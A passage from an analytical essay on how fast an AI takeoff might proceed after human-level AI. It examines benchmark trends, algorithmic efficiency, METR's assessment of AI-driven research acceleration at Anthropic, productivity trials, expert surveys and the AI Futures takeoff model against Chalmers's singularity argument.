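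How fast language models appear to improve also depends on the scale used. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. The best models' scores rose linearly, by 0.55 points a year. But the score also predicts how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes people, and a gain of 0.55 points corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because all the scores could be multiplied by any constant and still fit the data equally well.

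Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and task length seems to be one. This weakens his argument but gives his opponents little support, because the choice of measure doesn't affect how soon any machine arrives.

Linear gains can also be enough to pass human ability. In 2021 the best chess program had a rating 665 points above the highest any person has reached. At the average historical rate of 37.6 points a year, a program needs about 18 years to gain that many points. That is much too slow for a rapid takeoff, even though the gain is a much smaller feat than AI++. But developers spent less on chess computers after Kasparov's defeat, so the pace may reflect their budgets more than the difficulty of the problem.

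### How fast algorithms have improved

Algorithms may behave differently from chips, because a developer can use a better one without building a factory. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) sets one such estimate beside a fall in the cost of running models, and warns that the two aren't directly comparable. With some other estimates, they convert to these yearly rates:

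| Measure | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training for a fixed level of image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* |
| Training for image recognition, another estimate | 2.5-fold | Tadepalli |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | Tadepalli |
| Cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, 2022–2024 | 17-fold | *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* |

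Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are often higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold a year for modern models, from Ho and colleagues, but uses threefold for its own calculation. Multiplying that threefold gain by growth in hardware quality and investment gives about a tenfold increase in "effective compute" a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold. Even the lowest of these figures is faster than Moore's law, but a range that wide is a poor basis for predicting the length of a takeoff.

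It is also unclear how much of this progress came from new ideas. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than half the computing. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although their separate effects multiply to 21.7. Even with other innovations from the literature included, the total gain for small models was less than 100 times.

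Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The largest gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

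The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as companies use more computing power, even if nobody invents a better algorithm. Progress in algorithms looks exponential when each year's models are compared with an LSTM, but may almost disappear when they are compared with an early transformer. If this is right, we can't assume that algorithms would improve at the historical rate in a software-only takeoff, where the supply of chips doesn't grow. However, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations.

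Tadepalli estimates that r is only about 1 for the efficiency of AI, whereas the data on chips imply about 5. The estimates differ because research effort on chips grew by only about 7% a year, far more slowly than staff numbers at AI companies. But a workforce that more than doubles every year includes many newcomers and probably duplicates a lot of work, which may partly explain the low figure for AI.

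### Researchers who are also the product

People did the research behind all of these records. Better corn and new drugs don't do the research that leads to the next ones. Chips come closer to doing this, because engineers use computers to design them, but faster chips never made the engineers more intelligent. Population growth had a similar feedback, since better farming fed more people, who could then have more ideas, but they were presumably no more intelligent than their parents.

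In AI research, success could increase both the number of researchers and their ability. Historical data can help us estimate how much improvement would be needed to offset the growing difficulty of research. Keeping the pace constant would require research capacity to rise only about 14% with each doubling if AI behaves like chips, but about 150-fold if it behaves like corn. Earlier fields can't show how much capacity would actually rise, because their researchers did not improve by succeeding at their own research.

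## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

AI differs from these earlier fields because companies use their current models to help develop the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. But it wrote "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its successor by itself. The evidence so far therefore concerns whether people and AI working together produce better models sooner.

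### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the newest AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself.

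The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that growth was "around twice" as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

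METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

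We can't check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The conclusion is worth taking seriously partly because it surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

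The public index scores also cover only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR was uncertain how closely the scores track broader real-world ability. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has the same reservation but still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### A threshold for speed

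Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

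In August, Anthropic said in a published risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

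Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. This difference matters for safety policy but less for the length of the takeoff. A company whose progress doubles in speed once and never accelerates again would also meet the threshold.

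### More code and more AI-led work

Other measures track how much work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings used for the estimate.

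This is a very fast change in who does the work, but the work may not finish much sooner. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly, while people did the other 74% at their old speed, one task after another. The work would take 74% as long, so the pace would rise by about a third. If Claude worked only as fast as the people it replaced, the pace wouldn't rise at all. Claude might also be leading projects that nobody would have started without it. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI because using AI changes which work a company does.

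The same problem affects counts of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumed that each line is worth as much as before and that the code is no longer than it needs to be. If a researcher spends half their time coding both before and after code output rises eightfold, then in a standard economic model they get √8, or about 2.8, times as much done.

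Kwa's argument also shows that researchers' other work doesn't completely hold back coding. If half of a researcher's time went on tasks that AI couldn't speed up or replace, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects, and with them the amount of code. An eightfold increase is too large to fit this, unless the extra code is less useful, which it may be. One commenter replied to Kwa that when code is easier to produce, people can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. According to a guess in a post discussed on the Redwood Research blog in 2025, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

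Passing automated tests doesn't show that code is useful, either. METR reported in its *Notes* in March that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests on a common programming benchmark. This objection applies less to Anthropic's eightfold figure, which covers merged code, because somebody or something has accepted that code.

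### Asking programmers and timing them

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they reported that AI made them about 50% more productive on average. By this autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold increase.

METR (2026) gave little weight to an Anthropic staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also had its own evidence that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

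That evidence came from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. METR called the result a snapshot in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and the AI systems it tested are long out of date. The gap between the perceived and measured effects is still a reason to distrust surveys.

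METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR decided to change the trial's design because of these problems.

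So randomised trials, the best way to measure the benefit, have become harder to run as the benefit has grown. They also measure only the time per task. To learn whether AI shortens the development of a whole generation of AI systems, a company would have to randomise many entire research programmes.

### Choosing experiments

If writing code is no longer the main constraint, progress depends more on deciding what to try. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at running well-specified experiments but was much weaker at choosing goals. It also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

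In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill couldn't decide the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. AI models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

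This bears on whether a shortage of chips would hold back a large number of AI researchers. A laboratory that needs less than half the computing power to reach the same conclusion has, in effect, more than doubled its supply of chips for experiments. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed, but much weaker evidence that it can run a research programme. It had only eight tasks, and they supplied the research question, while Anthropic found that AI was weakest at choosing the question.

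METR's interviews with Anthropic's researchers had similar results. The researchers described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

### One doubling or many

If the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, a takeoff of 49 two-year generations would still last 49 years, down from 98. A rapid takeoff needs either much larger gains per generation or a pace that keeps rising.

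Progress has sped up before without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started to use reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is the 2024 acceleration arriving late. OpenAI's models caused the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic's showed none. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and its trend looks fairly straight before and after. If the second acceleration had come on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally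 did. They aren't, so each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

Combining data from several companies can show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it uses one company's models.

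Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence against a one-time jump with no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing such a jump at Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, but he thinks the internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. These interpretations all rest on the same few data points, and a jump followed by a moderately steeper line seems at least as plausible as a smooth curve.

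nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's aren't exclusive, since METR itself thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. They differ over why progress is still fast a year later. METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted part, so for now the public can't choose between them with much confidence.

Cotra points out that even maintaining a doubled pace of progress requires more and more help from AI. Better models come only partly from better algorithms, which in turn depend only partly on research labour. She estimates that doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. That takes four to nine times as much labour if labour and experimental computing matter equally. Because the problems have since become harder, the requirement has risen to perhaps tenfold. The estimate is sensitive to her assumptions. For example, making algorithmic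 progress 2.5 times as fast would take 6.3 times as much labour with equal weights, but only four times as much if labour counted for two-thirds.

In the research-returns model, AI's help must keep growing to hold software progress at twice its normal pace. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both normally triple every year. At twice that pace, software efficiency would grow ninefold a year, so research inputs would have to grow ninefold too. If hiring and new chips still supplied only a threefold increase, AI would have to make total inputs three times larger than they would otherwise be after one year, nine times larger after two and 27 times larger after three. If AI gave one large boost and then became no more helpful, progress would speed up and then gradually fall back to its normal pace.

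Later measurements could therefore show three different patterns. dprkay puts METR's current trend at about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. In the last row of this table, the pace doubles every year:

| AI's contribution to research | Points gained in each of the next three years | What later measurements would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | Falling from 29 towards 15 | New models score below the current trend |
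| Grows just enough to hold the new pace | 29, 29, 29 | Every 29 points take a year |
| Grows faster and faster | 58, 116, 232 | Every 29 points take less time than the last 29 |

If the middle row is right, AI's contribution would keep growing, but progress on the index would still be a straight line. Only the last row is the pattern that a rapid takeoff by self-improvement would produce, and one year of that pattern would not show that it will last. METR's interval for the past year, from 1.5 to 2.8, is so wide that telling even 29 points from 58 may take most of another year.

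The index may also stop tracking progress. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum, so scores could flatten even while real progress continues to accelerate. Pretraining loss is a possible supplement. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss curves (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If loss had also begun to fall faster in late 2025, without faster growth in computing power, nostalgebraist's explanation would be incomplete, because reasoning training can't affect pretraining loss. But loss would miss any acceleration that came from reinforcement learning alone.

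### Which of Chalmers's stages has AI reached?

Measuring a takeoff also requires knowing when it began. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. By that measure, AI has done something beyond the most intelligent human.

AI agents do much less well on ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large improvement in thirteen months, but the best of these models still falls short on most projects.

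Neither result settles which stage AI has reached. A single proof, even a great one, doesn't show that a system is better than the best mathematicians at all of mathematics, let alone at everything else. The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard than Chalmers's definition of AI, which requires only average human intelligence. An average person would presumably fail most of its projects, which call for trained professionals. Even the most intelligent human couldn't do all of them well without years of training in several jobs.

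If we date each stage by the first ability to reach it, AI+ arrived before the term was coined, because computers passed the best human at arithmetic long ago. If we wait for the last ability, it may be that neither AI nor AI+ has arrived. Mixing the two standards gives an absurd result. Someone who dates AI+ from the Riemann hypothesis, and AI from the day an agent first meets the professional standard on most freelance projects, would conclude that AI+ came before AI, which would give the first part of the takeoff a negative length.

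An average over all abilities would give a single date for each stage, but that date would depend on how much weight each ability gets. People who weight mathematics and programming heavily will think that AI went from average to exceptional within a couple of years, while those who weight physical work or long projects will think that this change has hardly started.

Chalmers's fallback is to track one measurable capacity at a time, which avoids the need to weight different capacities against each other. We can then date clearly when a machine matches an average person at that capacity and when it surpasses the best. In chess, a program improving at the historical average of 37.6 rating points a year would need about 35 years to go from an ordinary club player's rating of 1,500 to a world champion's 2,800. That is a slow passage from AI to AI+ in a single capacity, and progress in chess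 didn't improve the other capacities.

The natural candidate today for Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity, G, is skill at AI research, which, unlike skill at chess, can be used to design better systems. His induction has not properly begun for this capacity, because AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training unaided. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about the extension premise, since people are still doing the extending. It makes "within years" more believable for the step from AI to AI+ than it was when Chalmers wrote, but provides little evidence about the far larger step from AI+ to AI++.

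His argument also requires the capacities we care about to rise with G. The Remote Labor Index gives some support for this, since AI systems' success at freelance work has risen along with their skill at research. But both could have risen because companies trained larger models on more kinds of tasks. If so, improving only AI's research skill might improve its other capacities less.

For one part of research skill, choosing experiments, we can estimate how long AI took to go from well below the best experts to well above them. If the doubling time on TasteVal has held steady, it took about nine months: the best model of December 2025 was about 0.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, AI drew level with them in about June 2026, and by the autumn it was more than twice as efficient. The same trend would make AI a thousand times more efficient than it is now in two and a half years,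 but this kind of efficiency has a limit, because a researcher who already runs only the one decisive experiment can't run fewer by choosing better.

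## What experts and forecasters expect after human-level AI

Measurements cover only the part of the takeoff that has already happened, so any figure for the rest is a forecast. Most forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive, but a few surveys also cover what would happen next. The largest covers periods of two and thirty years after that arrival, which fit the fast and slow readings of "soon after" fairly well.

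### Two years or thirty

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each respondent answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and each question received only about 300 answers.

Respondents to one question were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. In the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "vastly better" meant "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

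The text of the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues gives the longer interval as 20 years. This is an error, since the preprint's table, the questionnaire and the published paper all give 30.

| Survey | Answers | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213–214 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 281–282 | 10% | 60% |

The median respondent therefore thought a breakthrough was unlikely within two years but more likely than not within decades. Respondents gave no figures for the years in between, but if the yearly chance of a breakthrough is constant over that period, the total chance passes 50% after about 22 years, which is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

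Another group estimated the chance that technology worldwide would begin improving dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years.

The last group judged an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median of the 299 answers was that the argument had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, but 47% of respondents thought this unlikely or quite unlikely, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely. The argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect, so someone can accept it without predicting that it will.

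These opinions hardly changed between surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but every median about what follows HLMI stayed the same. This is consistent with treating when HLMI arrives and how fast takeoff follows as separate questions, though people may simply choose round numbers when they have little evidence.

### Where the clock starts

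HLMI is a much higher standard than Chalmers's AI, which only has to match an average person. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as wiring a house. A single system that met this standard would presumably already be AI+, so the answers mainly concern the amplification premise and don't cover the time it takes to get from AI to AI+.

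The correspondence isn't exact, because HLMI could also consist of thousands of specialised machines, none of them generally intelligent. If robots turn out to be the hardest part of HLMI to build, a system could far surpass every human intellectually before HLMI exists. The takeoff might then be over before the starting point used in the survey.

The survey's end point is a lower bar than AI++, because HLMI would count as "vastly better" if it became a thousand times cheaper without becoming more intelligent. The 10% and 60% may therefore be too high as estimates for AI++, although we don't know how many respondents paid attention to that part of the question.

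An earlier survey used a starting point closer to what Chalmers calls AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and 75% within thirty years.

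This is a longer distance than in the later surveys, at least at the start, yet the thirty-year figure is higher. The difference may come from the sample, which included people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the medians were only 5% and 50%.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues found that small changes in a question could move the answers by decades. Respondents who were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain dates gave answers that implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The implied time was only 17 years when respondents were instead asked for the dates by which the probability would reach certain levels.

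All the questions with two-year and thirty-year figures used the first format. Nobody has tested whether this format affects answers about takeoff the way it affects answers about arrival. If it does, the same people would have predicted a faster takeoff if asked for dates.

The gap was even larger when Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. The date for a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks, although the two events seem nearly the same.

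Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether those who took part differed from those who didn't and found no differences large enough to matter much, so the wording of the questions is probably a bigger problem than the response rate.

### Newer panels and interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026. The institute's expert panel supplied the 2050 median date for AGI mentioned earlier, which assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it happens by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

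Panellists also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an average chance of 11%. AI++ would presumably bring about level 10 if it had been around for long, so most of the panel apparently doesn't expect it much before 2040. That is compatible with a rapid takeoff that starts in 2045.

*Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. A commenter objected that the result was misreported. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, not the probability of each scenario. The result is also less relevant to takeoff speed than it looks, because the scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, and AI could reach that level gradually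 or suddenly.

Interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons behind such opinions. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

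Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants suggested that companies have investors to impress, that people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities to join these companies, and that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews show what the disagreements are but not how common each view is.

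### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a more explicit forecast. It simulates the path from today's AI to superintelligence through five milestones, which compare with Chalmers's levels roughly like this:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Nearest of Chalmers's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI project | Unclear, since this is one skill |
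| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and do all AI research without people | Threshold of AI+, in AI research only |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the project's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one | AI+, in AI research only |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Threshold of AI+ |
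| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Between AI+ and AI++ |

The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. It then estimates how fast AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Once AI has replaced the human researchers, the speed of progress depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI gets better at finding them.

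If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better programming. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It is much like having r above 1 in the research-returns model, except that the acceleration comes from better judgement rather than more researchers. If taste improves too slowly, the acceleration dies out, and reaching ASI requires more computing power. The simulated outcomes range from a takeoff lasting a few months, starting at the Superhuman AI Researcher, to this kind of slowdown.

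Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who built the model, published both its results with his preferred settings and his own views:

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

The model's median takeoff is therefore longer than three years, and Lifland's is shorter. He adjusted the model's figures because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that researchers with plenty of AI labour would switch to projects that need fewer experiments. He thought that if the model had unknown mistakes, the real takeoff would more likely be slower than modelled, but that the omissions outweighed this.

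Lifland is much more confident of a fast takeoff than the researchers in the 2023 survey. His interval starts earlier, since an AI that can replace programmers may still be far from doing every task better than people. An earlier start should make the interval longer, so it can't explain his greater confidence. The disagreement might come from the end points, if respondents took "vastly better" to mean something well beyond ASI.

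ASI, like the superintelligence Davidson and Houlden describe, is probably well short of AI++. Lifland's 60% forecast therefore applies to the extension step and the beginning of the amplification step. Someone could accept it and still expect the rest of the way to AI++ to take decades.

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often, mostly for the date of the Automated Coder. Its December 2025 model put that date three to five years later than its previous model, mainly because the project had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. One reason the project gave was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that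 take a person three years, and he reduced that task length to one year.

A later revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), combined the task-length method with estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up research, which moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. All these revisions change when the takeoff would start. Since a change of method can move that date by years, forecasts of how long the takeoff would last don't deserve much confidence either. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates.

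METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that predicts rapid change without a taste-only singularity. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. But the model projects research output and efficiency, not intelligence, so it gives no date for AI+ or AI++.

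### Track records and reasons

Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar mistakes over shorter periods. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a commenter pointed out that this was only 5 of 15 problems. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before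 that survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

These errors are a reason to take early arrival more seriously. They are weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because people can underestimate how soon machines will solve hard problems and still be right about how long machines will take to improve themselves.

Accurate short-term forecasts don't settle the matter either. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 events about as accurately as people who expected it later. If a year of results can't show which of those groups is right, it probably can't show who is right among people who agree on the arrival date but disagree about the following decade.

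A forecast of takeoff length is only as good as the reasons for it, and the median of 10% is given without any. The AI Futures Model makes its reasons visible, so anyone who disagrees with a setting can change it and see how the result differs. But the project says that only some settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% is also a judgement, although he explains it.

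Some of the reasons Field and colleagues collected are easier to test. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The TasteVal results a year later are some evidence against this obstacle, at least for choosing experiments once somebody has set the question. One PhD student's objection was about ideas that change a whole field, which even experts can't reliably recognise in advance. A benchmark with known answers can't test the ability to recognise such ideas very well, and a takeoff that depends on them could be slow even if AI does all the routine research.

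## What a sceptic of rapid takeoff still concedes

A takeoff might last fifty years and still end in AI++. People who expect this don't think takeoff will be rapid, but they can accept Chalmers's whole argument as long as "soon after" means within decades. Hanson and Chalmers disagreed about whether such a mild conclusion is worth asserting.

### Is the slow reading too weak to matter?

Hanson objected that rising IQ scores (the Flynn effect) and cultural growth would lead to AI++ anyway, and Chalmers replied that both were far too slow to do so within centuries. This reply doesn't need a rapid takeoff, because AI++ within centuries would still come much sooner than the Flynn effect could produce it. At three points a decade, average IQ would rise by only 24 points if AI++ arrived eighty years after human-level AI, and by only 60 points if the takeoff lasted two centuries.

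Chalmers's answer to Hanson is much less decisive for culture than for IQ. Hanson thought growth was now fast enough to repeat the mouse-to-human increase of the last 100,000 years within centuries. Chalmers fairly objected that Hanson gave no argument for such a speedup, which would be more than 300-fold. But growth has sped up a great deal, and an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 7,000 times larger in three centuries. Nobody knows whether a community that much richer would be as far beyond ours as we are beyond mice.

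Even if Hanson is right about culture, Chalmers's conclusion still matters. Cultural growth makes people and their institutions more capable, whereas AI++ would be a machine that might have goals that people don't share.

Chalmers also wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. This argument doesn't depend on how long the takeoff lasts, but it does depend on when the singularity arrives. Someone who expects human-level AI in the year 2300 could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still leave the thinking to others.

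### Power gaps and adjacent generations

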